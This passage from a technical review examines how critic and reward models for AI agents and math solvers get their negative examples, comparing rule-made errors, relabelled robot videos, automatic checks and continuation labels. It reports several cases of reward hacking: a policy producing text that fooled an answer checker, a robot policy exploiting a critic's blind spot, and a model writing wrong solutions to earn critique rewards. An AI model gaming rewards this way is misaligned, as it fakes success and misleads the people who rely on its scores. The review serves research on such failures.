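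p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

With p = 0.3, the existing critic's error rates give 37% and PRISM's give 44%. These error rates are for steps, so the calculation is only an illustration. The paper's conclusion that false rejections merely slow the search down is true only if α is zero. Otherwise, a higher β also lowers the limit.

When PRISM replaced the original critic as the reward for training a small policy, the policy's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on the school-level problems of GSM8K. It rose only from 14.2% to 15.8% on the harder MATH-500, and fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on olympiad problems.

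### Learning the alteration instead of the error

The main objection to rule-made negatives is that a critic may learn to recognize the alteration instead of the error. This is shortcut learning, which *DynaCF* (2026) describes as relying on correlations that hold in the training data but don't match the intended task. Critics of written answers, for example, often favor length, tidy formatting or a confident tone. A critic trained on repeated clicks could lower its loss by rejecting every repeat without looking at the screen. It would then reject the second tap on "+" when somebody wants three sweaters.

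A related complaint is that random wrong clicks don't resemble real mistakes. Wang and colleagues raise this about earlier phone critics, including UI-Genie, which uses truncated and mixed-up runs. They use agents' real errors instead. Lee and colleagues respond with artificial errors that imitate real failures more closely, including clicks that land just outside a button, actions taken while a page is still loading, and wrong judgements about whether the task is finished.

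Imitating models' mistakes more closely may not be enough, however. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They studied the mistakes that models made in multiplication, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote rules to reproduce them. They inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the training solutions, following each with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They trained three small models to produce the admissions and corrections, but not the errors.

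The imitation was very good. For each of 100 real multiplication mistakes per model, the researchers drew 10,000 artificial errors at the same point, and these included the exact mistake at least 95% of the time. But the models still recognised real mistakes much less often than artificial ones:

| Model and task | Artificial errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
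| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the share of errors that the model went on to correct fell from 99% to 40%.

This is probably because mistakes depend on context. A rule puts a carrying error at a random place, where the model would usually have carried correctly, so the error looks surprising. The model's own carrying errors occur where it rates the wrong digit as likely. A model that has learned to flag surprising steps will therefore catch the rule-made errors but miss the ones a model makes itself.

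This experiment tested models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that were checking for the kind of mistake they make themselves. Another model's mistakes may be more surprising to a separate critic, but this doesn't help when the two models are closely related. In OS-Critic Bench, for example, the critic started from the same model that proposed the actions.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a more positive result for a different skill, recovering from earlier mistakes in a conversation. Models trained by reinforcement learning with artificial errors in their context had 43% higher accuracy than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning when the earlier mistakes were the assistant's, and 60% higher when they were the user's. But the models had to produce a right answer despite the mistake, which doesn't require them to identify it.

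### Cut, rewound and relabelled robot videos

Robotics offers better evidence on critics, because several groups have trained critics on altered videos and tested them on real failures. *ReWiND* (2025) plays part of a successful video backwards. If a robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed frames look as though it dropped the cup, and the critic learns to lower its score. *SOLE-R1* (2026) also reverses real videos, and in simulation it disturbs the robot's actions at random points in a run, so that some failures happen when the task is nearly done.

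In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes an example of failing to clean the pot, or of partly succeeding at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. A model proposes the new instructions, and another check removes labels that don't fit.

They then trained critics with and without these negatives and measured the average error on a progress scale from 1 to 5.

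| Training data | Whole benchmark | Real robot runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without cut videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial negatives helped a lot on the benchmark as a whole but didn't help on the real runs. All the benchmark's other failures were made by the same relabelling and cutting, though people had checked their labels, so the large gain mostly shows that the critic learned to score altered examples. But all three critics had also trained on real failures from the same robot platform as the real runs, which left the artificial ones little to add there. Nobody tested the critics on real failures from the other robots.

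Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Robometer*. Their critic learns to compare pairs of videos, including rewound videos and videos matched with the wrong instruction. They gave every video the same number of frames so that the critic couldn't judge by length. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the critic ranked failed and successful runs, where 1 is a perfect order and −1 is a reversed one.

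When the training data contained only successful simulated runs, adding these comparisons raised τ on new tasks from 0.63 to 0.74. Adding 1,929 failed runs raised it to 0.92. On videos of real robots, the corresponding scores were 0.31, 0.54 and 0.64. A critic can therefore learn something about real failures from artificial comparisons. It learned more from real failures, although adding them also enlarged the training set.

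The remaining weakness is in failures that closely resemble success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The Robometer critic separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.85 overall, but only 0.54, close to chance, when the robot had opened the wrong drawer. Randomly swapping instructions usually pairs a video with a quite different task, so a critic can reject the pair without checking which drawer moved.

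Training the robot's policy against this critic raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. With the simulator's signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The *RoboReward* critic did no better than Robometer, even though its training data included near-miss instructions. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training against Robometer.

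Luo and colleagues didn't retrain either critic with different negatives, so the problem may come partly from the underlying vision-language models, which are known to struggle with spatial descriptions. Some superficial changes don't easily mislead these critics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that the *RoboReward* critics gave more consistent scores than many larger general-purpose models when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning.

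## The model's own attempts, labelled by automatic checks

Researchers can let the policy act and collect its mistakes as negative examples for the critic, instead of inventing them. These examples are attractive because the critic will later judge the same policy or a similar one, so the training data contains typical errors in roughly the proportions the critic will meet. Each attempt may be right or wrong, so an automatic check has to label it.

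Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, compared invented mistakes with real ones. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to criticise and correct solutions to mathematics problems. For one version, the model inserted bugs into correct solutions and then criticised the flawed solutions. The bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. After training on 170,000 such examples, the model's accuracy at correcting solutions fell from 53.0% to 49.0%. Two versions trained on criticism of real solutions reached 55.1% and 58.3%.

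The real mistakes in that experiment came from seven other models rather than the model itself. Restricting the training data to any one of the seven changed the critic's ability to find errors by at most one point. At least in mathematics, whether a mistake is real seems to matter more than which model made it.

### Matching a recorded action

For phone agents, the usual check is whether the model's action matches the recorded one. *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the two actions to be of the same type, a tap to land inside the box around the element the person used, and typed text to mean the same as the recorded text.

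This check wrongly rejects any valid alternative, such as "Add to Cart" on the sweater page. It wrongly accepts an action that repeats an unnecessary step or a mistake from the recording. It could also accept a tap on a smaller button inside a large target element.

Matching also works only on recorded screens, so the policy's actions are tested only in situations the demonstrator reached. A critic trained this way is trained on few examples of the screens that follow a mistake, though an agent may spend the rest of its run on them.

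### UI-Genie

UI-Genie addresses this limitation by adding live exploration to the recordings. It trains an agent together with a critic, whose training set has about 517,000 samples. The critic is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and receives the goal, the five latest screenshots, short descriptions of earlier actions, and the proposed action. Declaring the task finished also counts as an action, so one critic can judge both single steps and whole runs.

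About 458,000 of the samples came from existing datasets, through three methods:

- **Matching.** Xiao and colleagues trained a first agent on the recordings, sampled its actions at recorded steps, and labelled them with the three criteria.
- **Corrupted trajectories.** They turned successful runs into failures by cutting them short, by replacing a segment with actions from another task in the same app, or by adding unnecessary steps at the end.
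- **Re-used errors.** They trained a first critic on the matched actions, tested it on further actions, and kept the wrong ones that it accepted as hard negatives.

The re-used errors are failures the critic was confident about. But they seem to come from a dataset's descriptions of the elements on each screen rather than from an agent's attempts. A language model rewrote those descriptions as actions, so some of the errors may be taps that no agent would propose.

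The remaining 59,000 samples came from exploration in a live Android environment. At each step the agent proposed ten actions, the critic scored them, and the search kept the five partial runs with the highest total scores. If the critic judged that a finished run had succeeded, every step counted as right. Otherwise, the agent tried five continuations from each step, and the step counted as right if at least one completed the task.

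Xiao and colleagues repeated this for three rounds and retrained both models as they went. The first round used tasks from the existing datasets, and the second added new ones written by a language model. The third combined tasks that had failed earlier with handwritten ones that needed more than ten steps.

Over the three rounds, the critic's accuracy on single steps rose from 68.2% to 79.6%. The agent's success rate on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, rose from 18.1% to 38.7%. The agent's improvement is good evidence that the whole system works, because AndroidLab measures success without using the critic.

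The critic's improvement is harder to interpret, because the test closely resembles the training data. The test has 1,050 pairs of right and wrong examples. In 600 of them, the wrong example is an agent's action that failed the matching criteria. In another 400, it is a run corrupted in the same ways as the training runs. Only 50 pairs contain failures from an agent's live runs. A critic that predicts whether an action matches the recording, instead of whether it works, would therefore score well. This also makes the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 72.9 on single steps, somewhat unfair. Gemini had no training on these datasets and may have lost points for accepting valid alternatives.

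The experiments also don't show whether the hard negatives helped. Xiao and colleagues removed the history from the critic's input, varied the number of screenshots, and trained separate critics for steps and runs, but they never removed the hard negatives or any other data source on its own. The hard negatives were already among the 458,000 samples used before exploration began, so the rise from 68.2% probably reflects the exploration data.

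When the critic chose the best of ten proposed actions, the share of steps that matched the recording rose from 60.3% to 63.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 64.9% to 65.2% for one with 7 billion.

### The expert's action against the model's

Comparing two actions requires a weaker assumption than labelling one right or wrong. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume only that an expert's action is usually better than the model's alternative. At each step of a successful expert run, they sample one action from the untrained model and discard it if it is identical to the expert's. Otherwise, they show the model both actions in random order. The model reasons about them and picks one, and reinforcement learning rewards it for picking the expert's.

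They defend the assumption by pointing out that the experts are people or specialised agents and that the untrained model performs far worse. This makes the labels right on average, but individual labels can still be wrong. If the expert searches a shop for "black sweater" and the model searches for "sweater black", the two actions are equally good, yet the reward treats one as correct. The model learns nothing useful from such a pair, though it might pick up the expert's phrasing.

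On 400 new pairs from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, training raised the share in which the critic chose the expert's action from 45.0% to 86.5%. The first figure is slightly below chance, as one would expect if a model tends to prefer its own mistakes. This gives some support to the idea that whatever misleads a policy also misleads a critic built from the same model. The second figure measures agreement with the expert, since the test pairs rely on the same assumption as the training pairs.

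Liu and colleagues use this stage to prepare a policy and don't use the result as a critic. The policy then learns to imitate the expert, and afterwards trains by reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves. They also tried other ways of training on the same pairs. The table gives averages, calculated from their results, across household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments.

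| First stage, before imitation and reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8 |
| Supervised training to pick the expert's action | 54.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation, which raises the expert action's probability relative to the alternative's | 56.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the choice, without written reasoning | 53.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the choice, with written reasoning | 57.9 |

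The pairs alone did not guarantee an improvement, since two of the four methods did slightly worse than skipping the stage. The full method did best on average, although the supervised version scored higher on household tasks in unfamiliar settings (92.8% against 91.5%).

Pairs sampled from a model with 8 billion parameters also helped one with 4 billion, so here too the mistakes didn't have to come from the model in training. The smaller model's success rate after imitation rose from 85.0% to 88.6% on familiar household tasks and from 83.6% to 91.0% on unfamiliar ones.

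### Matching a known answer

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs that check final answers in mathematics. When a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the programs recognised only about 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one difficult set of problems. On general science questions the figure fell below 60%. A program may not treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as equal, or 0.5π and 90° in geometry.

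In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at the same errors among the rejected answers. They had two language models check 226,000 answers that one such program had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of the answers, or 38.5%, to be correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

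For anyone collecting negatives, the share of rejected answers that are actually correct is the more important figure, and it grows as the policy improves. Let q be the share of the policy's answers that are correct and r the share of correct answers that the program recognises. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, the share of false labels among its rejections is

q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)]

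With r = 0.86, 12% of the negative labels are false when the policy is right half the time, 36% when it is right 80% of the time, and 56% when it is right 90% of the time. In practice, r also tends to fall as the policy improves. Huang and colleagues found that the programs recognised a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models.

A language model can recheck the answers that the program rejects. When Huang and colleagues added one, the combined checker recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. A policy trained with this checker averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with the program alone. A second model, fine-tuned for checking, recognised more correct answers, but the policy trained with it averaged only 55.6%. That policy had learned to produce text that fooled the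 checker. In separate tests, even empty characters or garbled text fooled many such checkers.

This danger is smaller when the checker only labels a fixed set of attempts to train a critic, because the policy isn't being trained to fool the checker. The danger returns if the policy later trains on that critic's scores and produces the next batch of attempts.

None of these checkers solves the problem Cobbe and colleagues found, that flawed reasoning can still reach a right answer. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such cases rare but give no figure.

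### SCRIT and written criticism

Checking a solution against a known answer can show that it is wrong, but not what the mistake is. Training a critic to write out its criticism takes examples of good criticism, and Tang and colleagues had their model write these itself. When the model criticised solutions directly, it often approved every step of a wrong one. Their method, SCRIT, therefore gives it a reference solution to study first.

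The reference isn't a textbook solution. It is another model's solution that reached the known answer, so nobody has verified its reasoning. The method has four steps:

1. Seven models solve the same problems, and the known answers separate right solutions from wrong ones. This gave 665,000 solutions, half of them wrong.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads a reference solution, criticises another solution step by step until it finds an error, gives a verdict, and writes a corrected version.
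3. The same model checks the corrected version without the reference. SCRIT keeps the criticism only if this check finds no errors.
4. The model trains on the surviving criticism with the reference removed, so that it learns to work without one.

Only 342,000 examples passed the check, and balancing right and wrong solutions reduced them to 170,000. About 92% of examples from school-level problems passed, compared with 27% from the harder olympiad problems. The check relies on the model's verdict. A stricter one could also have compared the corrected version's answer with the known answer.

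The check was still essential. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples, training with the check raised the critic's F1 for finding and correcting errors that people had marked from 37.8 to 40.2, while training without it lowered the score to 37.2. The unchecked data included critiques that approved every step and then correctly called the final answer wrong, which doesn't help a critic learn to find mistakes.

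With all 170,000 examples, average F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 58.9. Most of the improvement came from four of the five test sets. On the fifth, PRM800K, F1 rose only from 23.7 to 24.6. Accuracy at correcting deliberately incorrect solutions rose from 39.7% to 50.0%, but on the model's own solutions it rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. The model's own solutions are more often right to begin with, which leaves less to correct, but such a small gain is still only weak evidence that the critic learned to catch the model's own mistakes.

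The critic scored lower when trained on harder problems. F1 was 38.1 with 10,000 examples from problems on which the seven models gave many different answers, and 42.3 with examples from problems on which they gave few. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model writes more reliable criticism on easier problems.

### One model that solves and judges

Yang and colleagues simultaneously train a single model to solve problems and critique solutions. In what they call a first-order rollout, the model writes several solutions to a problem, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a second-order rollout, it writes several critiques of one of those solutions. A correct solution receives a reward of 1, and a critique receives 0.7 if its verdict matches the automatic check of the solution's answer.

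For each problem, the method keeps one right and one wrong solution for the model to judge, and drops the problem if its solutions were all right or all wrong. Without this balance, wrong solutions would outnumber right ones. A model with 7 billion parameters judged solutions with 78.6% accuracy when trained with balanced selection and 74.9% with random selection. The same model trained only to judge reached 73.8%. Training it to both solve and judge also raised its average accuracy at solving problems to 59.3%, from 56.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model didn't learn entirely from its own attempts, because it first trained on 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5.

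The reward for critiques is noisy because there are only two possible verdicts. A guess is right half the time, so many critiques earn the reward with bad reasons. To reduce the noise, Yang and colleagues had the model revise the solution using the critique and added a reward if the revision was correct. This improved both solving and judging on the MATH-500 problems, although they could run only one revision per critique.

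A more serious problem appeared when they rewarded only the critiques but still had the model write the solutions. The model drifted towards writing wrong solutions, which are easy to produce, and calling everything wrong. This earned the reward without any real judgement. The negatives were still the model's own mistakes, but they no longer resembled the mistakes of a model trying to solve the problem. Using a fixed set of solutions avoided this, and so did also rewarding correct solutions.

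### Labels from tests and experiments

When the output is a program, the check can run it against a test suite. The suite wrongly accepts a program that fails only on cases the tests leave out, and wrongly rejects a correct program whose output isn't in the format the tests require.

Experiments can label proposals that have no known answer. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, study agents that improve machine-learning programs by proposing a change, implementing it, and measuring the result. Each measurement may require training a model, which takes a lot of compute. They therefore train "idea-level critics", which predict from a description of a proposed change whether it will improve the current program.

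The training and test data consist of about 28,000 changes that Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed and implemented. The label records whether the new program scored higher than the old one, the same, or lower. It therefore describes one implementation of an idea, and can be misleading about the idea itself if the code was clumsy or the training run was lucky. Bai and colleagues removed programs that didn't run, which avoids some unfair rejections but leaves the critic with no training on ideas whose code tends to crash.

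For part of the data, they used five grades instead of three. They made 20 changes to the same program and compared each change's improvement, Δ, with the average μ and standard deviation σ of all 20:

z = (Δ − μ) / σ

A change counts as a big win if Δ is positive and either Δ exceeds 25% or z exceeds 2. Lower thresholds define medium and small wins. Comparing each change with the others accounts for how hard a program is to improve, but it also mislabels some real gains. For example, a change that improves the score by 5% counts as a tie if the other changes did about as well on average.

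Gemini also wrote the critiques that the critics first learned from. For 44% of the examples, at least one of its first eight attempts predicted the right grade. For another 32%, it needed a hint that ruled out its most common wrong answer. For the remaining 24%, Bai and colleagues revealed the grade and asked for reasoning that led to it. Because Gemini already knew the grade when it wrote this last group, the reasons it gave may be less trustworthy than the labels. Bai and colleagues then trained the critics with reinforcement learning on another 15,500 measured changes.

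The results on about 1,500 held-out changes look impressive until one considers how often the changes helped. According to the published shares of the five grades, 58.4% of the changes were improvements. If the test set has a similar mix, a critic could do quite well by always predicting an improvement:

| Critic | Three-way accuracy | F1 for predicting improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6% | 59.8 |
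| Always predicts an improvement (calculated) | about 58% | about 74 |
| Trained critic, 9 billion parameters | 60.7% | 75.6 |
| Trained critic, 35 billion parameters | 63.3% | 75.4 |

DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a general-purpose critic without this training, scored 58.1% and 73.6, almost exactly what the constant prediction would score. The trained critics beat Gemini by a large margin but are only slightly better than the constant prediction.

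A more useful test is whether the critics help an agent choose which ideas to try. Gemini proposed 16 ideas at a time, and the agent ran only the one the critic favored. On 20 tasks that the critics hadn't trained on, the average score was 30.4 without screening and 34.2 with either trained critic. But screening with the untrained versions of the same two models gave 32.5 and 32.7, so training on measured results accounts for less than half of the gain.

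Bai and colleagues also used the critics to provide rewards for training the model that proposes ideas. The critic judged each idea 16 times. If at most three verdicts disagreed with the majority, the system used the majority verdict as the reward. Otherwise, it ran the experiment. Only 36.3% of the ideas needed a real run, so 10,000 runs were enough for about 110 training steps instead of 40. The smaller model's average score rose to 25.2, compared with 19.6 when the system ran every idea.

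On the held-out changes, a similar threshold sent about 70% of the critic's errors to a real run. On the other 30%, nearly all the verdicts agreed. In training, errors like these go into the policy's reward, and no experiment corrects them.

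## Judging a step by whether the model can still finish from it

Continuation labelling uses the automatic check on final answers to label single steps. It keeps a solution fixed up to and including the step in question, and a model called the completer writes N different endings. If K of them reach the known answer, there are two common ways to turn K into a label y:

- **Soft label:** y = K/N
- **Hard label:** y = 1 if K is above zero, and y = 0 otherwise

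If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The hard rule marks a step wrong only when every continuation fails. *UI-Genie* applied this rule to its five continuations.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a critic's entire training set this way. It defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Two models each wrote up to 15 solutions to every training problem, and a 7-billion-parameter completer wrote eight endings from each step. This gave about 440,000 solutions with a hard label on every step.

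The resulting critics were somewhat better than critics trained only on final answers. When they chose among 256 solutions from a model with 67 billion parameters, accuracy was 93.3% on the school-level problems of GSM8K and 47.0% on a 500-problem sample of the harder MATH set, compared with 92.6% and 45.3% for the final-answer critics. As a reward in reinforcement learning, the step critic raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while the final-answer critic raised it to 31.3%.

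Wang, Li and colleagues also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the method. The hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time when a large completer wrote four endings per step. Agreement fell with more endings, and they attributed the drop to false acceptances.

### Finding the first wrong step with fewer rollouts

Labelling every step is expensive, since a ten-step solution with eight endings per step takes 80 rollouts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with a method called OmegaPRM. It looks only for the first wrong step, using a binary search. Suppose a solution has eight steps and first goes wrong at step 7:

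1. The completer writes eight endings from step 4. At least one succeeds, so the search assumes that steps 1 to 4 are right and moves to the second half.
2. It writes eight endings from step 6. At least one succeeds again, so only steps 7 and 8 are left.
3. It writes eight endings from step 7. All of them fail, so step 7 is the first wrong step.

The search takes 24 rollouts instead of 64. In general, a solution with M steps needs a number of rollouts proportional to N log M instead of N × M.

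The saving depends on every test being right, because one unlucky test sends the search into the wrong half. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a quarter of the endings from step 4 succeeded. If that is the true success rate, all eight endings would fail about 10% of the time. The search would then place the error in one of the first four steps and never test the step that was really wrong.

OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts from each search and looks for errors in those that failed, so the solutions to a problem form a tree. To choose the next rollout to search, it adds a bonus for rarely visited states to the score

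Q = α^(1 − c) · β^(ℓ/L)

where c is the success rate at the state where the rollout began, ℓ is the rollout's length in tokens, and α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 are constants. The score favors short rollouts that failed from a promising state. At equal length, a failure from a state with c = 0.9 scores about 1.7 times as high as one from a state with c = 0.1. The idea came from the "convincing wrong-answer" solutions that Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers, except that here the completer's success rate replaces a critic's score.

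With the same amount of computation, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which Luo and colleagues used 1.5 million. The gain in new information is somewhat less than 75-fold, because many of OmegaPRM's labels come from branches that share their opening steps.

The abstract reports that the method raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on the MATH sample from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking the most common answer, which gave 67.2% without a critic. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores added the other 2.2 points. A critic trained on the human labels of PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on labels from the same Gemini model's continuations from every step added nothing.

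### What a success count measures

The labels are noisy because they depend on the completer as well as on the step. Let r be the chance that a single ending from the step reaches the right answer. All N endings fail with probability (1 − r)^N, so the hard rule marks the step right with probability

1 − (1 − r)^N

| Chance of success per ending (r) | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
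| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A wrong step and a sound step can both have r = 0.1. The wrong step might be an arithmetic slip that the completer notices and repairs one time in ten, and the sound step might be the correct first step of an olympiad problem that the completer can finish only one time in ten. With eight endings per step, each step has a 57% chance of the label "right", so the slip is more likely than not to be falsely accepted, and the sound step has a 43% chance of being falsely rejected.

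Sampling more endings doesn't solve this. The soft label K/N has mean r and standard deviation √(r(1 − r)/N), which for r = 0.1 is 0.11 with N = 8 and 0.01 with N = 800. With 800 endings we would know that both steps have a success rate close to 10%, but we still couldn't tell which one was the mistake. The hard rule would almost certainly mark both as right, so it would stop rejecting the correct step but would accept the mistaken one. This fits the fall in accuracy that Wang, Li and colleagues saw with more endings.

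The model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer. They found errors in the reasoning of 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on the olympiad problems of OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. So Yang and colleagues' description of such cases as rare holds only for easy problems.

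Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuation labels train something closer to a value model, which predicts whether the policy will eventually succeed, than to a critic of the current step. Predicting success is a bad way to find errors, but it is useful for search. A search program can use r to decide which partial solution to continue, because even a correct step is a poor choice if the policy can't finish from it.

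### Continuation labels against model and human verdicts

Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, reached this view after their own critics performed worse than they had hoped. They then trained critics with 7 billion parameters on labels from different sources. Two sets of labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. One set came from eight continuations per step, and the other from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution and judged its steps. The human labels came from PRM800K.

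The table gives two scores. ProcessBench F1 combines the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must find the first wrong step, with its accuracy on correct solutions, which it must pass. Best-of-8 is the average accuracy across seven problem sets when the critic picks one of eight solutions to each problem.

| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
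| Continuation, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model's verdicts, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Training on human labels produced by far the best critic for finding errors, with less than a third as many samples as the new continuation data. But the two datasets also contain different problems and solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between the model's verdicts and the continuation labels is cleaner evidence against continuation labelling.

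The weakness was mostly on hard problems. On GSM8K, the critic trained on the new continuation labels scored 74.0, better than the 68.2 of the critic trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, it scored 19.4 and passed only 41.3% of correct solutions, while the critic trained on human labels scored 50.7 and passed 87.3%. This is consistent with many sound steps being labeled "wrong" because the completer couldn't finish the problem. The critic trained on *Math-Shepherd* data had the opposite fault, passing 93.8% of correct OlympiadBench solutions but finding the first error in only 7.4% of flawed ones.

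In the best-of-8 test, the critic trained on the new continuation labels came first and the one trained on human labels came third. The differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, better than any of these critics. The test is also biased because it counts only final answers, so a critic loses points for correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the critic trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the one trained on the new continuation labels and 3.8% for the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data.

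#### The consensus filter

To clean the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A critic trained on these scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, practically the same as one trained on the judging model's labels for all 860,000. At this size, the filter reduced the training data needed but didn't produce a better critic than the judging model's labels alone.

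The results were much better on a larger set, where filtering reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million:

| Labels | F1 before filtering | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 |

Increasing the number of unfiltered samples from 860,000 to 3 million brought no improvement, while increasing the number of filtered samples from 350,000 to 1.5 million brought a gain of 20 points. Noise, rather than a shortage of examples, seems to have limited the critics trained on unfiltered samples, although the two sets may also differ in other ways.

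The finished critic with 7 billion parameters scored 73.5, and one with 72 billion scored 78.3. The judging model scores only 61.2 on the same test. The smaller critic therefore did more than copy the judge, which suggests that the continuations added information the judge did not provide. The smaller critic also beat majority voting in best-of-8, by 67.6 to 66.2.

Like the GPT-4o filter in *OS-Oracle*, this filter probably discards many errors that are hard to see, and the training scores don't reflect that loss. It also needs a strong judging model, and much of what the critic learns comes from that model.

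#### Hard or soft labels

Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels hurt because many correct steps get a label below 1, which blurs the difference between correct and incorrect steps. They also tried a stricter hard rule on the unfiltered 3 million samples. Requiring more than one success in eight left F1 at 40.2. F1 then fell steadily as the threshold rose, to 29.5 when all eight endings had to succeed. The lenient rule accepts recoverable errors, but a stricter one apparently does more harm by rejecting correct steps on hard problems.

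Earlier work had found otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no substantial difference between hard and soft labels. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a critic trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Luo and colleagues had first removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model, so r may have been a better guide to correctness in their data.

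### Allowing for the completer's ability

The consensus filter uses a stronger model to correct the labels. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one by estimating how reliable the completer was on each problem. Their estimate is the share of the completer's from-scratch solutions that reach the right answer. They call this self-confidence, though it is a measured success rate rather than a self-reported one.

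A comparison with the human labels in ProcessBench found that continuation labels sometimes placed the first error too early and sometimes too late. They placed it too early mostly on problems the completer rarely solved, because it failed even from correct steps. They placed it too late when the completer could repair the first mistake and failed only after a few more had accumulated. On problems the completer usually solved, the estimated position was often close to the true one but slightly late.

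*SCAN* uses these findings in three ways. It takes training solutions only from problems that the completer solves fairly often. It accepts their right-answer solutions as correct without checking the steps, and spends rollouts only on the wrong-answer ones. Finally, it softens the labels just before the estimated error, since the true error may be there. For the two steps before the first one from which every ending fails, the label is

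y = min(c/s, 1)

where c is the step's success rate K/N and s is the completer's success rate on the whole problem. Dividing by s is meant to make labels from weak and strong completers comparable.

Suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time, and all its endings from step 7 of a solution fail. If six of eight endings succeed from step 5 and two of eight from step 6, dividing those success rates by 80% gives the steps labels of 0.94 and 0.31. Steps 1 to 4 keep the label 1, and step 7 gets 0. The sharp drop at step 6 makes it a likely place for the real mistake, but a hard label would have marked that step as correct.

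The correction accounts only for the difficulty of the whole problem. If a sound step starts an unusual route that is hard for the completer, c will be low even though s is high, and the label will still be too low.

Ding and colleagues first used a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters to label 101,000 samples, at what they put at 6% of the usual inference cost. A 7-billion-parameter critic trained on these scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as one trained on PRM800K. Adding 97,000 samples from two other completers raised this to 59.1. The breakdown of that last result is less flattering:

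| Problems | F1, human labels | F1, *SCAN* | Correct solutions passed, human labels | Correct solutions passed, *SCAN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.2 | 80.9 | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| MATH | 62.6 | 65.3 | 90.1% | 73.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 50.7 | 45.9 | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 44.3 | 44.2 | 86.3% | 53.1% |

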